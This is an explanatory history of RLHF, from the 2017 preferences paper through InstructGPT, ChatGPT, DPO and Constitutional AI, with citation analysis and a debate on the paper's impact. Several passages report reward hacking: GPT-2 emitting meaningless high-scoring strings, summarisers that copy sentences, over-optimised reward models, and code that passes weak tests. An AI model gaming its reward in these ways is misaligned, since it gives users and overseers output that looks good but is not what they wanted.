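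In 2018, Irving started a larger team to fine-tune language models, and it completed its first RLHF project the following year. The work needed much new infrastructure because the language models were growing at the same time. This team is the most plausible example of spending the paper helped cause. Christiano describes the Atari and robot project as "surprisingly successful", and a failure would have made a bigger, more expensive version harder to justify. But he had been interested in the approach since 2015, and both he and Irving already thought language models were the most important place to study it. The paper's success probably strengthened their case for more staff, but it was probably not the only reason they got them.

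How much OpenAI spent on the team is unknown. Its total spending rose by 80 percent in 2018, but spending on pay fell slightly, so the increase went on other things, probably mostly computing. OpenAI later wrote that it had realised in early 2017, before the paper came out, that its goals would take vast amounts of computing and eventually billions of dollars a year. The paper therefore did not cause the general growth in OpenAI's budget.

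In February 2018, after the paper was published, OpenAI (2018) announced gifts from several new donors, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. It also said that Hoffman was significantly increasing his contribution. The paper could have influenced these donors, given the timing and Tallinn's long-standing interest in AI safety. But OpenAI said the money would support staff and computing, and the achievements it mentioned were in robotics and the video game Dota.

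The rise in contributions for 2018 is also partly due to when one donation was counted. According to Schedule O, an attachment to OpenAI's tax return, a donor promised $20 million in 2017 but paid it in 2018. If contributions are counted in the year they were promised, they fell from about $53 million in 2017 to $30 million in 2018.

The team continued through several changes of leader. Irving left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over. Some members began applying the results to OpenAI's products, and this work became a separate team under Ryan Lowe. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and his co-author Jan Leike, who had moved to OpenAI from DeepMind, succeeded him.

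## How the method reached language models, 2017 to 2022

The team led successively by Irving, Christiano and Leike worked on language, which none of the 2017 experiments had involved. By 2022 its work had led to InstructGPT, OpenAI's models for following written instructions, and then to ChatGPT. If InstructGPT is essentially the Atari system with text in place of video, the 2017 paper already contained most of what later made the paper important. But the work of the five years in between deserves more of the credit if the team had to add the parts that made the method work on text.

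### An early prototype and a missed schedule

Christiano tried the method on language models almost at once. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he recalls that his colleague Alec Radford helped him build a prototype in mid-2017. It used an LSTM ("long short-term memory"), a neural network that reads text one word at a time and carries forward a compressed memory of what it has read. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up.

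Christiano dates this attempt to just before the release of the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in June 2017. A transformer can draw directly on any earlier word in a passage, and it trains efficiently on far more text than an LSTM. OpenAI built its GPT models on this design. The prototype used a kind of language model that was about to become obsolete, so its weak results were little evidence of what human feedback could do with a better one.

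Christiano still planned to finish a language version in the first half of 2018. By the end of that year he hoped to have a first prototype of iterated amplification, his scheme for using AI systems to help people judge harder questions. He later called both timelines "about 2.5x too optimistic". That estimate fits the release of the first language paper in September 2019. A ten-month project begun in mid-2017 would have ended in spring 2018, and one 2.5 times as long would have ended in the summer of 2019.

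The person with perhaps the clearest plan for the method was right about where to apply it next but badly misjudged how long that would take.

### Demonstrations before comparisons

Meanwhile, researchers at the two laboratories continued to work with Atari games. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* addressed two weaknesses of the 2017 system. An agent that starts by pressing buttons at random may never reach the interesting parts of a game, so the judge has nothing useful to compare. Comparisons also provide little information, only a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time.

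Ibarz and colleagues dealt with both by having an expert play the game first. They trained the policy to imitate the expert, collected comparisons between clips of its play, trained a reward model on them, and improved the policy with RL. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent has to explore a long way before it scores, preferences alone produced no progress. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Combining demonstrations with preferences also beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games.

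InstructGPT later followed the same order, with human examples first, then comparisons, then RL. Irving, who started OpenAI's language team in 2018, was one of the Atari paper's authors, so he may have brought the idea with him. But the idea was already well known. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had learned from human games before it improved through RL, and language researchers routinely fine-tuned their models on examples.

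In the same month, November 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set out a research programme based on the method. Leike and colleagues wanted to move from games to tasks that have no built-in score, such as answering emails, software engineering and running a business. They assumed that a network can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce it. Where people cannot evaluate a result unaided, agents trained in this way would help them train the next agent. They called this recursive reward modelling, and stressed that success was not guaranteed. The InstructGPT paper took its definition of alignment, acting in accordance with the user's intentions, from this programme.

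### GPT-2 learns to copy

The delayed language version appeared in 2019 as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues. Its eight authors included Irving, Radford and all three OpenAI researchers who had co-written the 2017 paper. They started from a version of GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI had trained on web pages. This version had 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

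A contractor read a passage and picked the best of four continuations. Offering four made better use of the time spent reading the passage. The reward model was a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that returned a score. The researchers then trained GPT-2 to write continuations that scored higher, using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy gradient method that OpenAI had published in 2017.

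The important addition was a penalty for drifting away from the original language model. The policy did not maximise the reward model's score $r$ alone, but

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the passage and $y$ is the text the model adds. $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training writes $y$, and $\rho(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the original model would write it. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so researchers call this the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from work by Natasha Jaques and others, who in 2017 had trained a network with rewards based on music theory.

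Suppose one summary scores 2, and the model in training has become 148 times as likely as the original to write it. The logarithm of 148 is about 5, so with $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is 0.5 and the net score is 1.5. Another summary scores 3, but the model has become 485 million times as likely to write it. The logarithm is then about 20, so the penalty is 2 and the net score is only 1. Training therefore favors the first summary, because the original model would almost never have written the second. With $\beta=0.03$ the net scores are 1.85 and 2.4, so training favors the second. The researchers used 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

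The penalty was essential. When the team removed it in a test that rewarded cheerful text, the model wrote meaningless strings that scored well, such as "easily easily easily!" Agents in the Atari runs with a frozen reward model had failed in the same way, by finding behaviour that the reward model overrated.

Ziegler and colleagues also gave a formula for the best possible policy under the penalty:

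$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \rho(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies the original model's probability for each text by a factor that grows with the text's score. It can therefore make a good answer common if the original model would occasionally have written it, but it can do little to promote one that the model would almost never write. The method thus depends heavily on the language model it starts from, which may be why the LSTM prototype disappointed.

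The results were mixed. Training on 5,000 comparisons was enough for the model to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and judges preferred its text to the original model's at least 86 percent of the time. For summaries, the team collected 60,000 labels, but the resulting models were what it called "smart copiers". They skipped irrelevant openings but copied whole sentences from the source, 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles.

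The contractors preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96 percent of cases for Reddit and 84 percent for news. They liked it even better when a program copied the first three sentences of the text. The researchers had told them to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and a copied sentence is quick to check. The reward model had learned what the contractors rewarded instead of what the researchers wanted, as had happened with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

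Ziegler and colleagues blamed the quality of the labels, and partly the 2017 practice of collecting them while the policy trained. That practice did seem to help with summaries. Models trained this way won about 65 percent of comparisons with models trained on labels collected beforehand, though the researchers warned that single runs varied a good deal. But a bug in any part of the system stopped all of it, and a careless judge's answers might already have shaped the reward model before anyone noticed the problem. The team decided that in future they would keep the reward model fixed while the policy trained and collect new labels in batches between rounds.

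### Better summaries, at a higher price

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues carried out that plan with larger models in the style of GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2. They fine-tuned each model on human-written summaries of Reddit posts before any RL. They also gave the judges detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. Judges now agreed with researchers on 77 percent of pairs, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other.

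Using 64,832 comparisons, the researchers trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose summaries judges preferred to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time. The figure was 43 percent for a model ten times as large that had learned only from examples. A model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still, and judges preferred its summaries about 65 percent of the time even after the researchers adjusted for their greater length.

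The team also measured the effect of optimizing too strongly against a reward model by training policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and having people judge the summaries. As the penalty weakened, the summaries improved at first and then got worse, while the reward model predicted continued improvement. At the weakest penalties, people tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored lower. The penalty delayed this failure, but researchers still had to choose a sensible value for $\beta$.

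The 2017 paper's argument about cost did not hold for language models. An Atari run had taken about five hours of judging and a day on one graphics processor. Stiennon and colleagues used thousands of hours of judging, and the RL for their larger model alone took about 320 days of processor time. Because of this expense, they did not test what spending the same money on better human-written examples would have achieved. Their result shows that training on comparisons worked better than training on the examples they had, which were whatever Reddit users had written.

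They suggested dialogue, translation and question answering as further uses. Christiano, who led the team, thought the result was polished enough for OpenAI's products.

### InstructGPT

A language model that has only learned to predict text does not reliably answer a question. Lambert gives the example of a large model asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with executive orders, plant breeders' rights and facts about the calendar. After further training, a model of the same size answers in two sentences.

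Ouyang and colleagues wanted to produce that change for any request, not just summaries. Most of the requests they used came from customers trying earlier versions of the models through OpenAI's website. Contractors had to invent requests to train the first version, because people seldom wrote plain instructions to GPT-3.

About 40 contractors, hired after a screening test, supplied the human data. The examples covered about 13,000 requests and the rankings about 33,000. A contractor ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per ranking and roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons in total. The pairs within one ranking overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the researchers treated them as separate pieces of data, so they had to process each ranking as a unit.

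The policy then learned to answer another 31,000 requests by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(x)\right]$$

The first part is the formula from 2019, except that the reference is now $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$, the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the written examples. The second part, weighted by $\gamma$, rewards the model for predicting ordinary text from its original training. The team added it because RL had made the model worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation from French. Adding it reversed most of the decline on those tests.

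The largest InstructGPT model had 175 billion parameters, the same as GPT-3. Contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of what to do. Training InstructGPT with RL took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

### Which model the small one beat

The best-known result is that people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size and had not been fine-tuned on human examples.

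The paper's first figure shows how often people preferred each model's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. The small InstructGPT scores higher than the plain GPT-3. The figure is easy to misread because GPT-3 also has 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that the small InstructGPT beat the SFT model.

*What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, makes this mistake. It quotes the result, wrongly adding that the larger model had supervised fine-tuning, to argue against Christiano's view that good written dialogues alone would have had much the same effect as RLHF. The small model had learned from both examples and comparisons, and plain GPT-3 from neither, so the small model's win cannot support that argument.

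Comparing the two fine-tuned models of equal size is a fairer test of what preference comparisons and RL add. People preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the SFT model about 73 percent of the time, which is a clear advantage but much less startling than people preferring a model to one about a hundred times its size.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 with a brief description of its training. OpenAI said it had used "the same methods as InstructGPT" but collected the data slightly differently. It started from a newer model in the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year.

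The data differed because of the move to conversation. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's side of example dialogues, with suggestions from a model. For the reward model, OpenAI picked random messages from conversations between trainers and the chatbot, generated alternative replies and had the trainers rate them. It then ran PPO, and repeated the process several times. Chat had accounted for only 8.4 percent of the customer requests used to train InstructGPT's reward model.

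ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT as well as InstructGPT. *What just happened?* reports that a researcher on the team described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web". In WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI project, a language model searched the internet to answer questions. It already had a question-and-answer format and RLHF training, and ChatGPT apparently reused much of its code.

OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT was often too wordy. It blamed trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more thorough, and over-optimisation of the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues had seen both problems two years earlier. Their reward model favoured long summaries more than people did. When an editor had improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76 percent of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 63 percent of the time.

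### The two systems compared

| Part | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What people judged | Pairs of clips, one to two seconds long | Rankings of four to nine written answers to the same request |
| Who judged | Contractors with brief instructions, sometimes the researchers | About 40 screened contractors in regular contact with the researchers |
| Where the policy started | Random behaviour | GPT-3, fine-tuned on human-written answers |
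| Reward model | Usually three networks, trained from scratch | One network with 6 billion parameters, built from a fine-tuned language model |
| From choices to reward | Bradley-Terry formula on the summed rewards of a clip | Bradley-Terry formula on a single score for the answer |
| RL method | A2C for Atari, TRPO for robots | PPO |
| Penalty for drifting from the starting model | None | KL penalty |
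| Labels gathered during training | Yes, throughout | Mostly beforehand, with some from models already trained by RL |

The reward model changed least. InstructGPT uses the same loss that Christiano and colleagues used to compare two clips, except that each answer gets one score instead of a sum over time steps. Later work also kept asking people for comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues had tried ratings from 1 to 10 in an early version, but good judges used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the model improved. The RL method changed only modestly, since all three in the table are policy gradient methods.

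Researchers dropped the ensemble, the selection of uncertain pairs and the allowance for random answers when they applied the method to language models, and do not seem to have needed them. Working out which moments in a clip deserved the reward also became less of a problem, because each InstructGPT training episode consists of one answer and one score.

Christiano and colleagues had concluded from the endless Pong rallies that people must keep judging while the agent learns, and DeepMind's announcement had presented this continuous feedback as a safety feature. InstructGPT mostly did without it. The KL penalty partly replaced it by keeping the policy close to the kind of text that the reward model had seen. Such a penalty makes sense only when the starting model is already fairly good. The Atari agents of 2017 started from random play, so a penalty for moving away from it would have stopped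 them from learning.

This change saved a lot of trouble, but people no longer corrected the model as it found loopholes. Instead, they saw the results at the end of a round and could correct them in the next.

### What had to be added, and what a reader in 2017 could expect

Most of the technical additions were within reach when the paper appeared. Jaques's work with the KL penalty came out in 2017. AlphaGo had shown the value of starting from human examples, and Christiano and colleagues cited it for that. Amodei had mentioned writing and technical support to a reporter within days of the paper's release, so language was not a surprising choice. Other groups were doing similar work. Ziegler and colleagues cited 2018 work that used human ratings to improve translation, and a separate group's 2019 project that trained a summariser against a reward model learned from human judgements. An informed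 reader could reasonably have expected somebody to try the method on text within a few years.

A reader of the 2017 paper could also have expected labels to become expensive when the method was applied to summaries. Labelers have to read the original post to judge a summary, and people disagree about what makes a summary good. The 2017 instructions for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, took only a few sentences because the goal was to move right.

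It was much harder to foresee that language models would soon write well enough to make people's choices between their answers worth collecting. Lambert writes that effective RLHF "requires a strong starting point", and no language model provided one in mid-2017. Christiano and Radford had looked for one and decided not to continue. GPT-2 could change style but summarised mainly by copying, and convincing results on open-ended requests came only with GPT-3.

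If the essay *What just happened?* is right, the wish to use human feedback was one reason OpenAI built language models good enough to benefit from it. The essay argues that Amodei justified scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly as a help to alignment research, and quotes his wish, in 2019, for a model strong enough to discuss human values. It also quotes Irving's recollection that, after struggling to make language models obey instructions, the researchers decided to "just make the language models stronger". The essay is a polemic against such reasoning, and it says that Christiano opposed the strategy, so the push for scale should not be read as part of the plan behind the 2017 paper.

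In 2017 OpenAI was a non-profit funded by donations and had no customers, so readers of the paper had little reason to expect that a commercial product would help bring its method to language models. Training InstructGPT took thousands of real requests, which showed what people wanted from a language model. OpenAI had these requests only because it had begun to sell access to GPT-3.

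## Citations and the paper's standing as the origin of RLHF

For its first five years, the 2017 paper mainly interested people who worked on RL, robotics or AI safety. After ChatGPT came out, anyone writing about how companies train chatbots had a reason to cite it.

### A paper posted the same day

Christiano and colleagues submitted their preprint to arXiv at 17:23 UTC on 12 June 2017. Google's paper introducing the transformer, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani and colleagues, 2017), followed 34 minutes later. Both papers appeared at NIPS that December. ChatGPT depends on both, since it is a transformer that OpenAI trained with human feedback.

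The transformer paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, became one of the most cited works in science. When Nature used three databases to rank works by citations from papers published in 2023, the paper came third, with between 9,395 and 19,348 citations depending on the database. By 2026 its total had passed 150,000. The highest of the three 2023 counts was about twice the lowest, so a citation count means little without the name of its database.

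The preferences paper is far behind the transformer paper, but still near the top of its year. Paper Digest's *Most Influential NEURIPS 2017 Paper* (2026) ranked it 15th among the papers from that conference, which had accepted about 680, and put the transformer paper first. Fifteenth place is remarkable for work that a reviewer found "rather incremental". The ranking doesn't show how large the gap between the two papers is. The preprint server lists two blog posts linking to the preferences paper and 123 linking to the transformer paper, which gives a crude idea.

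Much of the gap comes from how researchers use the papers. Those who model images or proteins may well use a transformer and cite its source, but they have a reason to cite Christiano and colleagues only if their work involves human judgements. The two papers also began with different readers. Vaswani and colleagues submitted theirs to arXiv's section on computation and language. The preferences paper appeared under machine learning, artificial intelligence and human-computer interaction, and the conference filed its poster under preference learning, games, control, RL and robotics. Someone who followed only new language research could easily have missed it.

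### Measuring delayed recognition

Some papers attract little notice for years and then become famous. Researchers who study citations call this *delayed recognition* and call the papers Sleeping Beauties. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on a paradox in quantum mechanics. Well-cited papers more often get instant credit, with most of their recognition coming within three to five years, according to *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* came out in June 2017, so its first five years ended a few months before ChatGPT's release.

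Earlier studies had used arbitrary cut-offs for how long a paper must go unnoticed and how many citations it must then receive. Ke and colleagues replaced these with a "beauty coefficient", $B$, which compares a paper's citations with a straight line drawn from its first year to its best year:

$$B=\sum_{t=0}^{t_m}\frac{\dfrac{c_{t_m}-c_0}{t_m}\,t+c_0-c_t}{\max\{1,c_t\}}$$

$c_t$ is the number of citations in the $t$-th year after publication, and $t_m$ is the year with the most. The numerator is the gap between the straight line and the actual count. Dividing by the actual count gives the gap more weight in years with few citations. $B$ is 0 if citations grow steadily along the line, and negative if they rise quickly and then level off.

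Two hypothetical papers illustrate how much the early years matter. Both peak at 1,600 citations in year 8 and have identical counts from year 6 onwards.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Neglected paper | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 297 |
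| Respectably cited paper | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 17 |

In year 5, the neglected paper adds $(1{,}000-10)/10=99$ to its total, and the respectably cited one adds $(1{,}000-250)/250=3$. The coefficients differ by a factor of 17, even though both curves would look like a sudden rise on a graph.

Ke and colleagues found a $B$ of 1,722 for a physics paper from 1951 that had few citations until 1994, and a $B$ of 22 for one from 1998 with a similar curve but a much lower peak. The 15 highest values in their analysis of 22 million papers were all above 2,000, according to *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020). Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between Sleeping Beauties and ordinary papers.

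Calculating $B$ for the 2017 paper requires its citation count for every year since publication, all from one database. Without those counts, its exact score is unknown, but the formula still gives an idea of what an extreme score would require. If the neglected paper in the table had received two citations a year instead of ten, its $B$ would be about 1,500, still short of the top 15. A paper this young therefore needs either a much higher peak or almost no citations before it, and the 2017 paper was already being cited in its early years.

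### Early readers outside the two laboratories

Specialists in preference-based RL noticed the paper at once and covered it in their December 2017 survey. On 15 November that year, before the conference began, Jessica Yung's Cambridge seminar, part of the series Engineering Safe AI, discussed it for an hour and a half. Matthew Rahtz's independent reproduction followed in 2018.

One reason more outsiders did not build on the paper may be that anyone starting from the published description first had to make the system work, an effort that took Rahtz eight months. Borrowing part of it was easier. In 2019 Daniel Brown, Scott Niekum and colleagues used much the same loss to train a reward network on ranked demonstrations of Atari games and simulated robot tasks, so that an agent could outperform the people or programs it had learned from.

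Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind wrote several of the best-known early papers that cite the work. They set out to improve the system with demonstrations, used the work as the basis of a research programme on alignment, and tried the method on text.

The community that cared about the paper for safety reasons was too small to make it famous. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a list of research on the safety of AI that could transform society, contains 92 formal technical papers from 2019 and 82 from 2020. If every one of them had cited Christiano and colleagues, they would have added fewer than a hundred citations a year. The true number of safety papers was higher, because the database's compilers aimed for full coverage only of organisations with a safety focus.

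A study of the wider field found little sign that the 2017 paper dominated its subject before chatbots. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a pre-August 2021 version of a map that groups papers by their citation links. They selected safety-related groups by searching for keywords, then checking titles and abstracts by hand. Three of the selected groups, with about 4,000 papers in total, dealt with learning a reward from people. The three most cited works in them were a 2009 survey of robots that learn from demonstrations, and papers from 2004 and 2000 on inverse RL, in which a system works out the reward from someone's behaviour.

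The older works had many more years to collect citations, so their lead does not mean that people were ignoring the newer one. Toner and Acharya also warned that research on reward learning with deep RL might sit in a general deep RL group, which they would not have counted, and the 2017 paper could have been in such a group. Even so, the groups they did count suggest what most researchers then wanted from human feedback. Much of the work aimed to make robots more responsive to individual users, and Toner and Acharya thought it fitted awkwardly under "AI safety".

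Other safety-related subjects had grown much faster. A 2015 paper on adversarial examples already had more than 6,000 citations by the same study's count. Work on learning from preferences did not grow that quickly until researchers found a use for it in language models.

The 2017 paper was therefore closer to the respectably cited paper in the table than to the neglected one. Specialists read it and built on it for about five years, and its citations almost certainly rose steeply once RLHF became part of commercial chatbots. Ke and colleagues found that the most extreme Sleeping Beauties tend to become important in a different discipline from the one that published them. The 2017 paper resembles them in this one respect, because its experiments were in games and robotics but it became famous for its method's use in language models.

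The later citations are also weaker evidence that people used the paper. Someone who rebuilt the system in 2018 had to understand it in detail, but an author who mentions RLHF in passing in 2026 can add the standard reference without using anything in it. The compilers of the safety database cautioned that citations show, at best, how much people discuss a paper, which is a poor guide to its importance.

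### How the method got its name

Christiano and colleagues did not call their method RLHF. Their title has "human preferences", while the two laboratories' announcements used "human feedback" and "human preferences". The same group of researchers kept changing the label over the next few years. It was "reward modeling" in the 2018 research programme, "human preferences" again in the first language paper in 2019, and "human feedback" in the title of the 2020 paper on summaries.

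By March 2022, when the InstructGPT paper was published, Ouyang and colleagues were using the modern name, "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF). ChatGPT then made the term known to a much larger audience. Toner and Acharya's keywords for a study published a month before the InstructGPT paper included "human feedback", "reward learning" and "scalable supervision", but not RLHF. This is only weak evidence that the term was not yet standard, since a search for "human feedback" would also find the full name.

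At the end of 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues used RLHF as the name of a field that includes robotics as well as language models. Which work counts as the origin of RLHF depends on how broadly the term is read. Taken literally, it covers any system that learns by RL from people's reactions, including TAMER, in which a person rated an agent's behaviour as early as 2009. Most people now use it more narrowly to mean training a neural-network reward model on human comparisons and then training a policy against it, a combination that first appeared in 2017.

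### Who gets the credit

Accounts of RLHF differ in how much they credit to the 2017 paper. Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, is described on a personal website as "the co-inventor of reinforcement learning from human feedback". Lambert more modestly calls the paper the primary reference in a textbook. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute many of the fundamental techniques to control and robotics.

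Reading lists show what newcomers learn. *RL from Human Feedback (RLHF) Reading List* (Rifaki, 2026), a Stanford guide from April 2026, puts the 2017 paper third, after InstructGPT and a 2023 paper on a simpler training method. The list is not chronological, so third place does not weaken the paper's standing as an origin. None of the first six entries is from before 2017, although Rifaki describes the subject as training "language models and agents from human preferences instead of hand-designed reward functions". The Paris group was trying to do this in 2012, though not with language models.

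Ke and colleagues describe a mechanism that could help produce such a gap. In the *cumulative advantage* model, which the historian of science Derek de Solla Price introduced, a paper's chance of receiving the next citation is proportional to the number it already has. A paper with 500 citations is ten times as likely to receive the next one as a paper with 50. In a related model, authors copy some of their references from the papers they read. Someone who learned about RLHF from the InstructGPT paper would find the 2017 paper cited there as its source, and could copy that citation without reading the work from 2012 or 2016.

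Both models normally favour whoever comes first, but the papers on preference-based RL had only a modest lead while the subject was small. The great majority of readers arrived later, through language models, so the starting point that mattered was the one cited in the InstructGPT paper.

The people who built InstructGPT had good reason to cite the 2017 paper, so copying is only part of the explanation. The work from Atari to ChatGPT was one continuous research effort involving several of the same people, and InstructGPT's reward model still used the 2017 loss. The 2016 paper by Wirth and colleagues closely resembles the 2017 system but has no similar connection to OpenAI's language models.

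The 2017 paper is best described as the origin of RLHF as AI companies came to practise it. It showed that a deep network could learn a usable reward from people's comparisons, and the researchers who applied the method to language started from that system. The general idea of learning a reward from preferences and then applying RL was at least three years older. Christiano and colleagues did not claim to have invented it, and that claim comes from later accounts.

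Naming a single origin also leaves out the people who made the method work on text by adding the drift penalty, the written example answers and the carefully supervised labelling. A historian of ChatGPT might reasonably start with the InstructGPT paper, as Rifaki's list does, and treat the 2017 paper as a precursor.

### Human comparisons in 2026

Developers have since found ways to do without each main part of the 2017 system. In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), the second paper on Rifaki's list. DPO keeps the human comparisons but removes both the separate reward model and the RL.

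DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under the drift penalty, which Ziegler and colleagues had given in 2019. That formula turns a reward into a policy. Rafailov and colleagues ran it backwards, so that a policy implies a reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}+C(x)$$

As before, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\rho$ is the original model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The term $C(x)$ depends only on the request $x$, so it cancels when someone compares two answers to the same request. Putting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the predicted chance that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$:

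$$\hat P[y_1\succ y_2]=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},\qquad d=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\rho(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\rho(y_2\mid x)}$$

Suppose training has made the first answer 20 times as likely as before and the second answer half as likely. The logarithms are about 3.0 and −0.7, so with $\beta=0.1$ the difference $d$ is 0.37, and the predicted chance that the person chose the first answer is 59 percent. If the person did choose it, training raises its probability further relative to the second. The developer trains the language model directly on the stored comparisons, with the same cross-entropy loss that Christiano and colleagues used for their reward model.

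DPO therefore keeps the oldest parts of the 2017 method, comparisons and the Bradley-Terry formula, and drops the parts that usually lead people to trace RLHF to 2017.

Another change replaces the human judge with a language model. In *Constitutional AI*, also on Rifaki's list, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) wrote a set of principles and had the model choose which of two answers fitted them better. These choices supplied the comparisons about harmlessness, while people still supplied those about helpfulness. The comparisons then trained a reward model in the usual way. Unlike the program that gave synthetic feedback in 2017, a language model has no true reward to base its choices on, and it may misapply the principles or share the faults of the model it is judging.

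RL with automatically checked rewards departs furthest from the 2017 paper. A program compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs code against tests, and gives a reward if the result is correct. This is ordinary RL with a reward function that someone wrote in advance, much like the Atari score. It can provide millions of rewards without a human judge, and it doesn't depend on whether an answer looks convincing. It can still go wrong in the way the boat race did, because code can pass poor tests without doing what the user wanted.

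These methods can be used together. DeepSeek's recipe for its R1 model, published in January 2025, used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic. For general requests, where fixed rules could not separate good answers from bad ones, a later round of training added reward models based on preferences.

The leading laboratories publish too little to show what share of their 2026 training relies on human comparisons. Much of the training in reasoning and coding now relies on automatic checks, and AI judges can produce comparisons far more cheaply than people can. Human comparisons matter most where quality depends on judgement, as with tone, clarity or how to handle a sensitive request. Developers also need them to check whether an AI judge's choices match those of the people it replaces.

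## Whether the paper's influence was large, and whether it was good

People disagree about whether the 2017 paper changed much, and whether the change was good. The disagreement is sharpest among researchers who worry about advanced AI, the group the paper was meant to help. Some of them think RLHF turned language models into a mass product, drew a lot of money into AI and shortened the time left to make it safe. Christiano thinks RLHF contributed little to these effects and did a fair amount of good.

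The dispute is about the paper's counterfactual impact, the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. Citations can't settle the question, because a widely cited paper may only have brought forward, by some months, a method that was coming anyway.

### Days or weeks

Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release. He defended the work mainly by arguing that it made sense to build the basic method first and then tackle the harder alignment problems. He also argued that more ambitious schemes, such as debate, needed the same method for learning a reward from an expensive judge.

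Critics said that RLHF made AI systems more useful, and therefore more profitable, which hastened the arrival of dangerous ones. Christiano answered that RLHF did not yet matter much to anyone's revenue, and that imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He added that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody else would have developed it.

In a footnote he added long afterwards, he made what he called a wild guess that he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days. They cover all his work on RLHF and early language models, so the 2017 paper can account for only part of them.

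Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied under the essay that he was "very confused" by Christiano's view so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

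Christiano objected that one could credit too many other events with an effect of that size, including the invention of the transformer and Google's early decision not to scale up language models. Habryka then explained his calculation. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, thought it could vary by about half depending on circumstances, and attributed half of that variation to products. The variation due to products was therefore $50 billion to $125 billion, and $10 billion is 8 to 20 percent of that.

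Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was counting, and said he would probably accept an increase of 2 to 5 percent. He also pointed out that his own objection was flawed, because many events can each have a $10 billion effect without the total becoming absurd. If 100 independent events each raise or lower investment by $10 billion, many of the effects cancel, and the total typically changes by $\sqrt{100}\times 10=100$ billion dollars, not 1,000 billion.

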